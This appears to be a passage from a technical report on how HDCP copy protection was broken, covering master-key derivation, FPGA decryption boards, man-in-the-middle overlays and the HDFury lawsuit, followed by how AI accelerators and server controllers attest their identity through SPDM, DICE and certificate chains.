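The group got access to the secrets through flaws in the security processor. NVIDIA had fixed these flaws in its newer chips, which would normally limit the damage to customers with old ones. But the fix did not help the licensor, because a device key from an outdated low-end card is just as useful for computing the master key as one from the latest model, and the old cards were still on sale with valid keys inside.

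Falcon's later history suggests that fixing the known flaws did not make it secure. According to Wanda, after someone broke the startup security of Nintendo's Switch console, Nintendo tried to recover by relying on a later Falcon in the console's NVIDIA chip. Attackers broke that Falcon too, using a different method.

Because the cards shared a storage secret, the group did not have to attack each one separately. If NVIDIA had also made the encryption depend on each chip's unique number, the group would have had to recover that number from every card, which would have raised c. The group would probably still have recovered the master key, because it physically had every card, the cards all had the same flaws, and repeating the attack 45 times is manageable.

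Intel's key scheme did far more damage. If a stolen device key had revealed nothing about the others, the owner of one of these cards could have used its key to decrypt the video that the card sent to a display, but not to impersonate a licensed display to somebody else's film player, because a graphics card has only a source key. Under HDCP 1, the group could derive every source and sink key from about fifty keys, including those for KSVs that the licensor had never issued.

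NVIDIA had little reason to guard against this. Its engineers were protecting their own cards' keys and may not have known that the security of every other manufacturer's products depended on how well they did it. The manufacturers who put keys in their firmware updates were even more careless. With several hundred licensees, the licensor could hardly count on the number of leaked keys staying below forty.

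### Forty-one monitors

Researchers at Stony Brook University showed that an attacker could recover the master key without relying on NVIDIA's mistakes. They recovered the device keys of 41 HDCP monitors with Irwin's 2001 attack, which works without opening the device, and then computed the master key using Crosby and colleagues' method. They used commodity hardware, and the monitors showed no sign of damage.

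Forty-one is close to the minimum, so the researchers either chose their monitors by KSV or had some luck.

Storing a display's key more securely does not prevent Irwin's attack, because the attack uses the answers that the display must give to take part in the handshake. The Stony Brook researchers concluded that copy-protection systems need strong renewability, the ability to restore security after a break by replacing what the attacker has learned. HDCP 1 could revoke single devices but could not replace its master key in televisions that people already owned.

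### Intel's claim that using the key would take a chip

After confirming the key, Intel argued that few people could do anything with it. Waldrop told Fox News that anyone using it would have to "implement it in silicon", which means designing and making a computer chip. According to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, he also said that Intel did not believe the key could be used in software.

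Two weeks later, Rob Johnson and Mikhail Rubnich of Stony Brook released software that could decrypt HDCP video on an ordinary PC, as Mason (2010) reported in *Software HDCP workaround released*. HDCP's cipher manipulates individual bits, which is easy for a dedicated circuit but slow for a general-purpose processor. Johnson and Rubnich used bit-slicing, which arranges the data so that each processor instruction works on many separate bits at once.

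Help Net Security's *HDCP encryption/decryption code released* reports that the code processed about 180 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels on a 2.33 GHz Intel Xeon processor, and that a single core was not quite fast enough for full high definition. That speed is equivalent to about 27 full-HD frames a second. Films run at 24 frames a second and much television at 30 or more, so a second core would have been enough for most purposes.

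Intel was therefore wrong about decryption but right that software alone was not enough. Someone still had to capture the encrypted video from the cable, and full-HD video is roughly 150 megabytes a second at 24 frames per second and more than 370 at 60. A PC's normal video ports only send video, so they could not capture it.

Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) repeated a press comment that Hollywood should worry about black-market equipment, perhaps from China, rather than a program that anyone could download. A reader replied the same day that developing a custom chip costs about $30 million on average, but that an attacker could instead use a programmable card costing $300 to $500. Such a card uses an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure and later change.

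Lomb and Güneysu (2011), in *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware*, implemented all of HDCP's cryptography and the necessary video processing on a low-cost FPGA. The work was the degree thesis of Benno Lomb, a final-year student at Ruhr University Bochum supervised by Tim Güneysu. They placed a commercially available circuit board between a Blu-ray player and a television. The board intercepted the encrypted video, decrypted it and sent it to an unprotected screen, without either device detecting it. The materials cost about €200 (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP*, 2011), less than the reader had estimated.

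Güneysu said that Intel's statement about the difficulty of making a chip had prompted the project, and that it aimed to find out what a complete break would cost. He didn't expect pirates to use the board, because they had simpler ways to copy films. He was more concerned about government offices and the armed forces. Once the master key was public, any outsider who could tap an organisation's cable could read the screen, even if the organisation relied on HDCP to keep the picture confidential.

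### Adding pixels to an encrypted film

Andrew Huang, a hardware designer known as bunnie, used the master key to change what a television shows without decrypting the video. His device, the NeTV, connects between the player and the television and can run a strip of Twitter messages across a political debate. He explained how it works in bunnie studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*. MITM stands for man in the middle, an attacker who sits between two parties and can alter their messages.

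1. The player and the television carry out their usual handshake, and the NeTV records both KSVs and the random number as they cross the cable.
2. A small computer in the NeTV uses the master key to compute the device keys that belong to those KSVs, and from these the total that the player and television share.
3. An FPGA uses the total to run HDCP's cipher in step with the player's.
4. For each pixel, the FPGA either lets the encrypted original through or substitutes a pixel of its own, encrypted just as the player would have encrypted it.
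5. The television decrypts all the pixels in the same way and displays the combined picture.

The computer cannot always finish the second step in time. The NeTV therefore stores the total from the previous connection, which works because the same player and television always produce the same total. If the owner has connected a different device, the NeTV simulates unplugging the cable for 150 milliseconds, which restarts the handshake. The NeTV also removes picture formats it cannot handle, such as 3D, from the list that the television sends to the player.

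Both ends of this connection are genuine, licensed and unmodified. The handshake succeeds. The comparison that the source repeats about every two seconds also succeeds, because it tests whether the two ciphers are still synchronized and does not check the pixels. HDCP 1 has no integrity check that would let the television detect changes made to the video in transit.

Huang thinks the designers left this out on purpose. High-definition video links make many errors, and viewers hardly notice even if one bit in 10,000 is wrong. A full-HD frame has about 50 million bits, so at that rate each frame would contain about 5,000 errors, and a television that checked whole frames would reject nearly all of them. To avoid this, manufacturers would have had to pay for much better cables and error correction. The omission did little harm to the film studios, who wanted to stop people from copying the picture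 and had less reason to fear that someone would alter it. It would be a serious defect in a link that carries instructions or the results of a calculation.

Huang also had a legal purpose. He argued that the DMCA's ban on circumvention could not apply to a device that never decrypts the film. The NeTV cannot set up an HDCP connection by itself, since it needs the KSVs of a real player and a real display. In the version of his paper for the December 2011 conference where he presented the device, Huang called this a proof of purchase, which in his view used up the licensor's rights over the connection (bunnie, 2011). A lawful commercial use for the master key would also make it harder to treat possession of the key as evidence of piracy.

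The board's sale did not test his argument in court. One reader of bunnie studios pointed out a weakness in the argument. The NeTV was an affordable board that already had the right connectors for anyone skilled enough to program a device that strips HDCP's encryption.

### Revocation and the other ways to copy a film

Cablefax, a cable industry trade publication, still listed the lock-out mechanism among HDCP's features when it reported on the published master key. The licensor could still revoke a single stolen key, but revocation could not keep out anyone able to compute new keys, as the researchers had warned in 2001.

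Boxes that remove HDCP's encryption existed before the master key was published. A reader of bunnie studios recalled that people had built them from the same decryption chips used in licensed televisions. According to a commenter on Schneier on Security, the licensor tended to revoke the keys of such boxes, and the published master key would let their makers generate replacements. Another commenter reported buying a $25 HDMI switch outside the United States that removed the encryption, though a third doubted that such cheap devices were common. These remarks are anonymous, but they suggest that the published key helped the boxes' makers mainly by letting them replace revoked keys.

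The master key was less useful to people who copied films, because copying from the cable is inconvenient. At 24 frames a second, two hours of uncompressed full-HD video fill about a terabyte, while a Blu-ray disc stores the same film in compressed form in at most 50 gigabytes. Programs that copied the compressed film directly from the disc were already freely available, as M+E Daily's *Implications of Reported HDCP Encryption Crack* mentions. The article also reports an unnamed intellectual-property lawyer's opinion that the break had "no commercial meaning".

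Some material was more exposed because the cable may have been the easiest place to copy it. One of Schneier's readers gave the example of television programmes on digital video recorders, which obeyed the broadcasters' copying restrictions. Another mentioned Super Audio CDs, whose original digital recording nobody had yet managed to extract.

### Licences, lawsuits and the dispute over what HDCP was for

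Intel maintained that HDCP would remain effective, and Waldrop told Mastis that it was still a secure way to prevent piracy. Intel expected its licensees to keep using it, and said it could take legal action under the DMCA against anyone who released a device using the published key.

Writing for Princeton CITP, Felten called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". Anyone could now decrypt the video on a cable or build a device that passed as licensed, he wrote, so HDCP had lost both properties it was meant to provide. Yet he expected little to change for consumers. The large electronics companies would keep taking licences, and HDCP would keep causing trouble between people's players and televisions. He regarded it less as a security system than as "a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

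Felten and Intel disagreed less about the facts than this suggests. Both expected manufacturers to keep their licences, and Intel said that much of the remaining protection came from contracts and courts. But Felten's description of the cryptography was the accurate one. The Stony Brook and Bochum projects soon removed most of the technical obstacles that Waldrop had cited. A lawsuit can punish the seller of an unlicensed device, but it cannot stop players from working with the device.

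A broken handshake could still be worth having, because the publication of the master key did not take away the legal protection it gave film studios. Fred von Lohmann, then a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had explained the law in 2006 in the comments on one of Felten's articles for Princeton CITP. A studio could not simply mark its signal "do not copy" and sue manufacturers whose devices ignored the mark, because the DMCA does not require them to respond to it. The studio needed encryption or some kind of handshake to get the law's protection.

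Huang's experience supports Felten's view that HDCP shaped the market. A device that adds text to a film need not copy anything, but it normally has to decrypt the picture first. Huang wrote that the licensor was very reluctant to approve such products because it feared someone would convert them into copying devices. A manufacturer who went ahead anyway, he wrote, had to worry that the licensor would revoke its keys. A commenter on Felten's article, who signed as an HDMI developer, complained that a small company had to pay $15,000 for an HDMI licence, another $15,000 for HDCP keys and $100,000 for compliance tests before it could sell a new kind of video box.

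These examples show that the licence kept some products off the market, but not that this was its main purpose. A licensor that sincerely wanted to prevent copying would also have refused to license devices that decrypt films. HDCP may also have stopped some casual copying, since most people will not program a circuit board to record a television programme. Even after the key was published, licensed manufacturers could still lose their business if they broke their contracts.

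## HDCP 2: certificates, a distance check and conversion to older versions

HDCP 2 removes the flaw that let an attacker break HDCP 1 with about forty device keys. Each HDCP 2 sink has its own private key and a certificate signed by the licensor. But people kept their old televisions, and in 2015 a company began selling a box that delivered HDCP 2-protected video to displays that did not support HDCP 2.

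### The new handshake

HDCP 2 uses published algorithms: RSA for the public-key steps, AES for encrypting the video, and HMAC-SHA256, a standard way to compute a check value from a message and a secret key. Version 2.2, which Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) defines, has a 3072-bit signing key for the licensor and a 1024-bit key pair for each sink. Every source stores the public half of the licensor's key. When a source and a sink connect for the first time, they go through these steps:

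1. The source sends a 64-bit random number.
2. The sink returns its certificate, which contains a 40-bit identifier, the sink's public key and the licensor's signature.
3. The source checks the signature. It then chooses a random 128-bit secret, encrypts it with the sink's public key and sends it.
4. The source looks for the sink's identifier on the revocation list, which the licensor has also signed.
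5. The sink sends a random number of its own, decrypts the secret with its private key, and returns a check value that depends on the secret. This must arrive within one second.
6. The source starts the locality check by sending another random number. The sink must return the correct check value within 7 milliseconds.
7. The source sends an encrypted session key, waits at least 200 milliseconds and starts the encrypted video.

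The secret in step 3 belongs to one pair of devices. The specification calls it a master key, but it is unrelated to HDCP 1's master key. The source can store this secret and skip the slow RSA calculation the next time the two devices connect, in which case the limit in step 5 drops to 200 milliseconds.

The locality check is meant to stop people from relaying a film to a distant viewer over the internet. Light travels about 2,100 kilometres in 7 milliseconds, so a sink that answers within that time can be at most about 1,050 kilometres away. The real limit is lower because signals travel more slowly in cables and the sink needs time to calculate. The check can therefore exclude a television on another continent but not one in the house next door. If the check fails, the source may repeat it, up to 1,024 attempts in total, so a relay on a network with variable delays has many chances to return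 one reply in time.

As in HDCP 1, the source sends no check value for the picture itself, so the sink cannot detect changes made to it in transit.

### Why collecting keys no longer exposes the licensor

In HDCP 1, every device key was a set of sums from one secret table, so anyone with enough device keys could work out the table. HDCP 2's handshake allows the licensor to generate each sink's key pair at random. If the licensor does so properly, one sink's private key doesn't help an attacker find another's. In a sink, only the signature on its certificate depends on the licensor's private key.

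A toy version of RSA shows why a pile of signatures does not give that key away. Suppose the licensor's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign a certificate whose fingerprint is 5, the licensor raises 5 to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. A source checks it by raising 14 to the third power:

14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5.

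The remainder is 5, as it should be.

An attacker who opens many sinks collects many such pairs, but he could have made valid pairs without opening any. If he picks 8 as a signature, then 8³ = 512 = 15 × 33 + 17, so 8 is a valid signature for the fingerprint 17. He can also combine pairs, much as he could combine HDCP 1 keys. The product of the two signatures, 14 × 8, leaves 13 after division by 33. The product of the two fingerprints, 5 × 17, leaves 19, and 13 is a valid signature for 19.

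However, he needs a certificate whose fingerprint is 17 or 19. The real system computes the fingerprint with the hash function SHA-256 and places it in a fixed format that fills all 3072 bits. The numbers he gets by working backwards or by multiplying will almost never have that format, and even if one did, he would have no practical way to write a certificate that matches it. To sign a certificate of his choice, he would need the private key. He could find it by splitting the public number into its prime factors, which is easy for 33 but beyond any publicly known method for a well-chosen 3072-bit number.

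A sink's own key is much shorter, at 1024 bits, which is short by current standards. But someone who factored a sink's public number would learn only that sink's private key. The licensor used the longer key where a break would affect the whole class of devices.

### What one stolen key is worth

Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture*, part of a manual for programmable chips, lists three items that a manufacturer must load into a sink: a secret constant, the RSA private key and the certificate. Someone who copies all three from one television can build any number of sinks that pass the handshake. That person can also decrypt recordings of video that other people's players sent to that television, because the television's private key is enough to recover the secret from step 3.

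Revocation works against him because, unlike a holder of HDCP 1's master key, he cannot compute a replacement key. He has to extract one from another device, so he incurs the per-device cost c each time.

Someone who sells 10,000 decryption boxes with the same stolen key in all of them pays c only once. But the licensor can buy one box, read the identifier it sends to every source and add that identifier to the revocation list. All 10,000 boxes then stop working with any player that has the new list. Giving each box its own key would avoid this, but would cost c × 10,000. The stolen key keeps working with each player until that player receives the new list, and a player that stays offline and plays only old discs may never receive it.

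### Why the authentication is not mutual

The source in an HDCP 2 connection has no certificate. According to Digital Content Protection LLC, the source's only secret is a 128-bit number, the Global Constant, which is identical in every HDCP 2 device and given only to licensees. This was still true in version 2.3. Intel's *DisplayPort IP User Guide* tells manufacturers to load a source with the constant alone, and Granite River Labs (2021), a test laboratory, also describes the constant as common to all devices.

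So only the sink proves its identity. In HDCP 1, each source had its own KSV and device key, but an HDCP 2 source has no identifier that a sink could look up on a revocation list.

The shared constant does not make the authentication mutual either. The devices use it after the handshake to encrypt and decrypt the video, so an impostor without it can complete the handshake and fails only when he tries to send a picture that the sink can decrypt. At most, the constant shows that the source belongs to a group of many millions. An impostor can take it from any HDCP 2 device and then succeed completely, and the licensor could not replace it without cutting off all the devices that customers already own.

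As with HDCP 1, film studios may not mind this gap. But it let an attacker pose as a source and send a television any message, which mattered in 2012.

### The flaws in version 2.1

The cryptographer Matthew Green analysed version 2.1 in *Reposted*. He found two flaws in how the protocol combined its parts, but none in RSA or AES themselves.

The first concerned pairing, the storage of a secret for later connections. Some sinks have no safe place to keep the secret, so the sink encrypts it with a key that only the sink holds, and the source stores the result. In version 2.1, the source had too much influence over this encryption. Without opening either device, an attacker who had recorded one connection could pose as a source, start another connection and make the sink undo its own encryption. This revealed the secret from the first connection, which the attacker could use to decrypt the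 recording and perhaps to impersonate one of the devices later.

The second flaw was in the locality check, which had two forms, one of them for sinks too slow to calculate an answer in 7 milliseconds. The devices agreed on a form through messages that had no protection against tampering. An attacker between them could make the two devices use different forms, which would give a distant sink as much time as it needed. The attack would not work against a sink that supported only the slow form.

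Green at first believed that HDCP 2 was not yet in use. When he learned otherwise, he took his article down for a time so that manufacturers could fix their products. Martin Kaiser confirmed the pairing flaw on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone. Alon Ziv, of the security company Discretix, had found the locality flaw earlier.

The licensor fixed both flaws in version 2.2. The encryption of the stored secret now depends on random numbers from both devices, so a source can no longer repeat an earlier encryption at will, and the two forms of the locality check now require different answers. Green thought these changes appeared to solve the problems, at least in new devices. The 2012 specification still required version 2.2 devices to work with those built for versions 2.0 and 2.1.

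### Version 2.3 in 2025 and 2026

The licensor issued the latest version, 2.3, for HDMI cables in February 2018 and for DisplayPort, the other common video connection, in January 2019. It was still the highest version in W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2026), a list dated 7 May 2026 that browsers and video sites use to refer to HDCP versions.

The design has changed little. Intel lists the same 3072-bit and 1024-bit keys for version 2.3, along with AES encryption, revocation lists and a locality check. But in July 2021, the licensor published a correction that required manufacturers of source devices to upgrade the locality check within 18 months, according to Synopsys' *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3*.

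Intel supplies circuit designs for HDCP 1.4 next to those for 2.3, so manufacturers can still build the older protocol into new products.

### Serving older displays

HDCP 2 lets the supplier of a film decide whether old equipment may show it. The source marks each stream as Type 0 or Type 1, following instructions from the software that plays the film. Any HDCP device may receive Type 0 video. Version 2.2 devices must not send Type 1 video to HDCP 1 devices or to repeaters that support only version 2.0. The licensor later extended this ban to all version 2.0 and 2.1 devices.

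Type 0 video can reach an HDCP 1 television through a licensed converter. The converter is a repeater that acts as an HDCP 2 sink on one side and an HDCP 1 source on the other. It collects the KSVs of the displays behind it and reports them to the HDCP 2 source, which can check them against its revocation list because HDCP 2 identifiers have the same format as KSVs. It also sets a flag to signal to the source that an HDCP 1 device is present, and it must not pass on Type 1 video.

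These reports do not stop a copier who buys a licensed converter and connects it to a device with a forged HDCP 1 key. The HDCP 2 handshake between player and converter succeeds, as it should, and the copier receives every Type 0 film without attacking HDCP 2. A new protocol that must still support an older one therefore inherits the older one's weakness, even if the new protocol is itself sound.

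Suppliers can avoid this by marking everything Type 1, but then customers with older televisions cannot watch. Even Type 1 protects a film only if the receiving devices obey the mark. The source and the repeater exchange a check value, so nobody can change the mark on the cable between them unnoticed. But the check cannot stop a repeater from ignoring the mark if its maker designed it to, because the repeater has the decrypted video.

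### The HDFury lawsuit

In November 2015 LegendSky, a Chinese company, began shipping the HDFury Integral, a box that connects between a player and a display. The company promised on its website that customers could watch HDCP 2.2 video, including Netflix, on displays without an HDCP 2.2 input, and a buyer told TorrentFreak that the box worked. The first pirated copies of 4K video, which has about four times as many pixels as full HD, appeared a few days after the box began shipping, according to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”*. The timing suggests that the pirates may have used an Integral, but doesn't prove it.

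The licensor and the film studio Warner Bros. sued LegendSky on 31 December in a federal court in New York. Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) lists fourteen HDFury products. LegendSky advertised only one of them, the Integral, for HDCP 2.2. The plaintiffs had tested three, including the Integral, and alleged that each one decrypted protected video and passed it on unencrypted, which would violate the DMCA's ban on selling circumvention devices. They also accused LegendSky of false advertising for suggesting that the licensor had approved its products, and pointed out that LegendSky had stated on its own website that selling a box that removes HDCP encryption for an incompatible monitor is illegal.

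LegendSky answered in March 2016 that its devices converted protection to an older version, such as HDCP 1.4, rather than removing it. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims* summarises its case. LegendSky argued that a DMCA exception for making two computer programs work together allows such conversion, and that the licensor's agreement lets licensees convert. It added that Netflix, Disney, NBC and CBS had bought its devices for legitimate purposes, and countersued for defamation and monopolisation.

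The agreement between licensor and licensees supported LegendSky less than it may seem. The plaintiffs maintained that LegendSky had no licence, and even a licensed converter must stop Type 1 video. If a streaming service marked a film Type 1, the Integral could show it on an HDCP 1 display only by ignoring the mark or by hiding the display from the player. But the purchases by broadcasters and studios are good evidence that the boxes had uses besides piracy, such as playing video on expensive older projectors.

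The two sides also disagreed about whether the video leaving the Integral was encrypted, which a court could have tested. The answer mattered a great deal for LegendSky's legal defence, but it made little difference to someone who wanted to copy a film, because he could decrypt HDCP 1.4 video with the published master key.

Nothing in the complaint suggests that LegendSky had broken HDCP 2's cryptography. To pass the handshake, the Integral needed both a certificate signed by the licensor and the matching private key, so it probably contained keys that the licensor had issued for a genuine sink. The plaintiffs did not explain where the keys came from or mention revoking them, although HDCP 2 was designed to make revocation effective against this kind of device.

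The parties settled in 2016. LegendSky withdrew its digital-to-analogue converters but kept selling the 4K devices that had prompted the lawsuit, TechRaptor reported. This roughly matches the distinction LegendSky had drawn, since an analogue signal cannot carry HDCP and a converter must remove the encryption to produce one. In a similar case, another seller, Ace Deal, agreed to pay $5.2 million and stop selling devices that removed HDCP, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016). Because LegendSky settled, the court never ruled on whether converting HDCP 2 to a broken older version counts as circumvention.

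## How AI accelerators and server controllers prove their identity today

The parts of an AI server identify themselves much as an HDCP 2 display does, except that their certificates trace back to the hardware vendor instead of a licensor. NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI accelerators, documents this for several of its data-centre products, and outside researchers have reconstructed much of the rest. In these accounts, the server's software or a remote verifier checks the chip. None describes an accelerator that checks its controller and stops working if the check fails.

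### SPDM, the common language

Parts from different manufacturers need a shared set of messages to check each other. Most server makers use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which the industry association DMTF maintains. ISO/IEC published it as an international standard in February 2026, under the title *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) calls the component that starts a conversation the requester and the one that answers the responder. A full exchange has five stages:

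1. The requester asks which versions and features the responder supports, and the two agree on algorithms.
2. The requester fetches the responder's certificate chain.
3. The requester sends a fresh random challenge, and the responder signs it with its private key.
4. The requester asks for measurements, which are usually fingerprints of the responder's firmware and settings. The responder can sign these too.
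5. The two agree on session keys and encrypt what follows.

Only the first stage is compulsory, so a component can comply with SPDM without being able to prove its identity. A buyer who reads "supports SPDM" on a data sheet has to ask which messages the component supports.

DMTF also leaves key generation to manufacturers. It strongly recommends generating a different key for each device from strong random numbers, because SPDM's security depends on identities that are hard to copy. A manufacturer could ignore this advice and still send correct SPDM messages. NVIDIA's old graphics cards, which all protected their HDCP keys with the same secret, show how harmful such a shortcut can be.

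### An H100's identity, from the factory to the data centre

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has a confidential-computing mode, meant to let cloud customers run AI models without the cloud company being able to read their data. Its internal workings are mostly secret. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced them together from patents, talks, experiments and the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver.

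During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret identity key into each GPU's fuses. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it measures its first firmware and certain hardware settings and uses the results to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The GPU uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, and uses the attestation key to sign reports.

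A customer's software then checks the GPU as follows:

1. It collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU, and the other three, including NVIDIA's root certificate, come from the driver.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one.
3. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
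4. It requests a signed report, which contains 64 measurements and identifies the firmware and driver versions.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of approved measurements for those versions and compares them with the report.
6. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer outlines the same process, starting with a nonce.

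Public accounts differ on which of the GPU's internal processors signs the report. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as the signer, while an NVIDIA talk suggests it is the FSP. An answer in another forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 ...*, says it is a partition of the GSP. Gu and colleagues reasonably point out that this makes no difference to a customer, who has to trust all of these processors anyway, but it would matter to someone estimating how hard the key is to extract. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, still describes the system as difficult to inspect.

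The mode is designed to protect against an attacker who controls the server and can tap the connection between the main processor and the GPU. It is not designed to stop someone who opens the GPU's package and probes the wiring inside, which its designers considered highly impractical. That assumption may be fair for a dishonest employee of a cloud company, but it is less safe for an owner with a laboratory, many GPUs and a strong reason to extract a key.

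### DICE: keys that change with the firmware

The H100's attestation key depends on both a secret in the chip and the firmware that the chip runs. A standard technique for making such keys is DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. In outline, the device computes a chain of secrets:

secret 1 = H(device secret, fingerprint of the first firmware)

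secret 2 = H(secret 1, fingerprint of the second firmware)

H is a one-way function, so nobody can compute the device secret from secret 1. The device blocks access to the device secret before the first firmware starts. It generates a key pair from each later secret.

If an attacker modifies the first firmware, its fingerprint changes, which changes secret 1 and everything derived from it. The modified firmware cannot sign with the old keys because the device no longer produces them.

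Legitimate updates also change the keys, and the vendor cannot issue a new certificate each time a customer installs an update. The device therefore uses a lower-level key, which stays the same, to sign certificates for its new keys. DMTF calls these alias certificates. They can include the firmware's fingerprint, which lets a verifier see what the device is running.

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates for BlueField-3, a network processor that has its own operating system. The top three are part of the firmware image. NVIDIA writes the fourth into write-protected memory during production. BlueField-3 generates the last two each time it starts and keeps them in memory that loses its contents without power. The fifth contains a fingerprint of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a fingerprint of the firmware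 that runs afterwards. BlueField-3 signs its measurements with the private key for the sixth certificate. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same arrangement for a network card.

### Controllers and switches

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers a switch tray for the GB200 NVL, a rack-sized AI system. The tray contains a small main processor, a reconfigurable chip, a BMC and two switch chips that carry data between accelerators. Each of these components has an external root of trust (eRoT), a separate security chip that stores a private key and signs fingerprints of the firmware in the component's flash memory. The main processor also has a trusted platform module (TPM), a widely used type of security chip, which signs measurements of the software that loads the operating system.

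The BMC is one of the components being checked, and it also collects the evidence about the others. A verifier outside the server logs in to the BMC and sends a nonce. The BMC passes the request to an eRoT, waits for the signed measurements and makes them available for download. It doesn't have the eRoTs' private keys, so someone who hacked it could block or delay a report but not sign a false one.

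This protection works only if the verifier chooses the nonce. NVIDIA's command-line tool lets the verifier omit it, and the BMC then generates one. A verifier that accepts the BMC's nonce can't tell a new report from an old one saved by a hacked BMC. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, the equivalent instructions for BlueField, tells the client to generate a new nonce for each request.

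An eRoT also leaves a gap that a key inside the component would not. Its signature shows that a genuine eRoT read certain firmware from the flash memory beside it, but only the board's wiring links that firmware to the switch chip or BMC that is supposed to run it. A determined owner might be able to move a genuine eRoT and its flash memory to a different board and still obtain valid reports.

### Which component does the checking

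NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* defines attestation as a host or platform verifying a device. It lists NVIDIA's NVLink 6 switch chip, BlueField-3, and the ConnectX-7 to ConnectX-9 network cards. The verifier can also be another company. Intel, for example, runs a service that checks up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request.

SPDM also lets a responder demand the requester's certificate and signature, which DMTF calls mutual authentication. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) records that version 1.1 introduced mutual authentication and that version 1.2 deprecated its simpler form, which was part of the challenge messages. Devices can still authenticate each other while setting up an encrypted session. An accelerator could therefore use SPDM to check the server's BMC. The accelerator's manufacturer would still have to decide how the device responds if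 the BMC fails the check.

DMTF also mentions closed systems in which two particular components communicate only with each other. It lets a vendor install one component's public key directly in another at the factory, without a certificate. A manufacturer could use these provisions to pair an accelerator permanently with one controller. DMTF leaves the security of these closed systems to whoever builds them.

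NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists eight SPDM commands, far fewer than the standard defines. A requester can use them to negotiate, fetch certificates, send a challenge and collect measurements. The list omits the commands for setting up a session and those that let a responder send its own requests. A device with only these eight commands can prove its identity but can't ask another device to do the same. The list may not cover everything NVIDIA sells, since NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM* offers encrypted SPDM messages on request.

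The H100 goes further by setting up an encrypted SPDM session. The NVIDIA driver in the customer's virtual machine is the requester, and the GPU is the responder. Gu and colleagues describe how the customer's software checks the GPU, but they don't describe the GPU checking the driver or the BMC.

The GPU must be put in a "ready" state before it accepts confidential work, and the user gives permission for this after their own software has checked the GPU. A user who didn't care about the result could presumably change the software and give permission anyway. This is a sensible way to protect customers from a fake or misconfigured GPU, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants to break a rule.

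The H100 runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. On boards with an eRoT, both the eRoT and permanent code in the GPU check the first processor's firmware, and that processor then checks the next one's. So NVIDIA already makes accelerators that block functions when a check fails. But the check covers only the firmware the GPU is about to run, so genuine firmware passes regardless of which controller is in the server.

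Gu and colleagues list the BMC among the routes an attacker might use to change the GPU's settings. In confidential mode, NVIDIA limits what an untrusted server can reach by using a firewall to hide most of the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations through which a server configures it. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million locations in the relevant address range on two H100s. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. The firewall does not check the server's certificate, so an approved server would get no more access than any other.

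Binding an accelerator to an approved controller would therefore be a new function for the NVIDIA hardware described in these documents. Another vendor may already sell an accelerator that does this, or NVIDIA may have one that it hasn't described publicly. Many of the components already exist, since the BMC in NVIDIA's switch tray has an eRoT with a private key and a certificate.

### Who can issue an identity

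NVIDIA delegates some certificate signing to authorities below its root. For the TPM in the switch tray, NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes a root authority, a second authority whose key NVIDIA keeps at its headquarters, and further authorities for the manufacturing facilities. The facilities' authorities certify individual devices. Someone who steals a facility's key can certify false devices, but NVIDIA can revoke that facility's certificate and keep the root. Revocation would also hurt owners of genuine devices that the same authority certified, because those devices would fail verification too.

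Only some products let owners add their own certificates. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that owners cannot add them to eRoTs. BlueField-3 and ConnectX-9 keep NVIDIA's certificate chain in the first of several storage slots and let customers put their own chains in others. However, BlueField's BMC interface supports only the first slot, so a verifier who uses it still has to rely on NVIDIA's chain.

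The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, is drafting a common method for owner-issued certificates, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. An owner would first ask the device for a certificate request, a message that contains the public key to be certified. SPDM already has such a message, but it is signed only with the matching private key. The signature shows that something holds that private key, but it could be a program on a laptop rather than the device. The draft therefore puts the request and a nonce in an envelope, which the device signs with a key the owner can already trace to a trusted root. The owner checks the envelope, signs a certificate and loads it into the device.

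Owner-issued certificates give a company with hardware from several vendors a single root to check against. They also limit the harm if a thief steals a vendor's root key, because the owner relies on the vendor's signature only while enrolling a device. Devices enrolled before the theft keep their owner-issued certificates, and counterfeits the thief makes later lack them. For devices that arrive after the theft, the owner would need other evidence that they are genuine.

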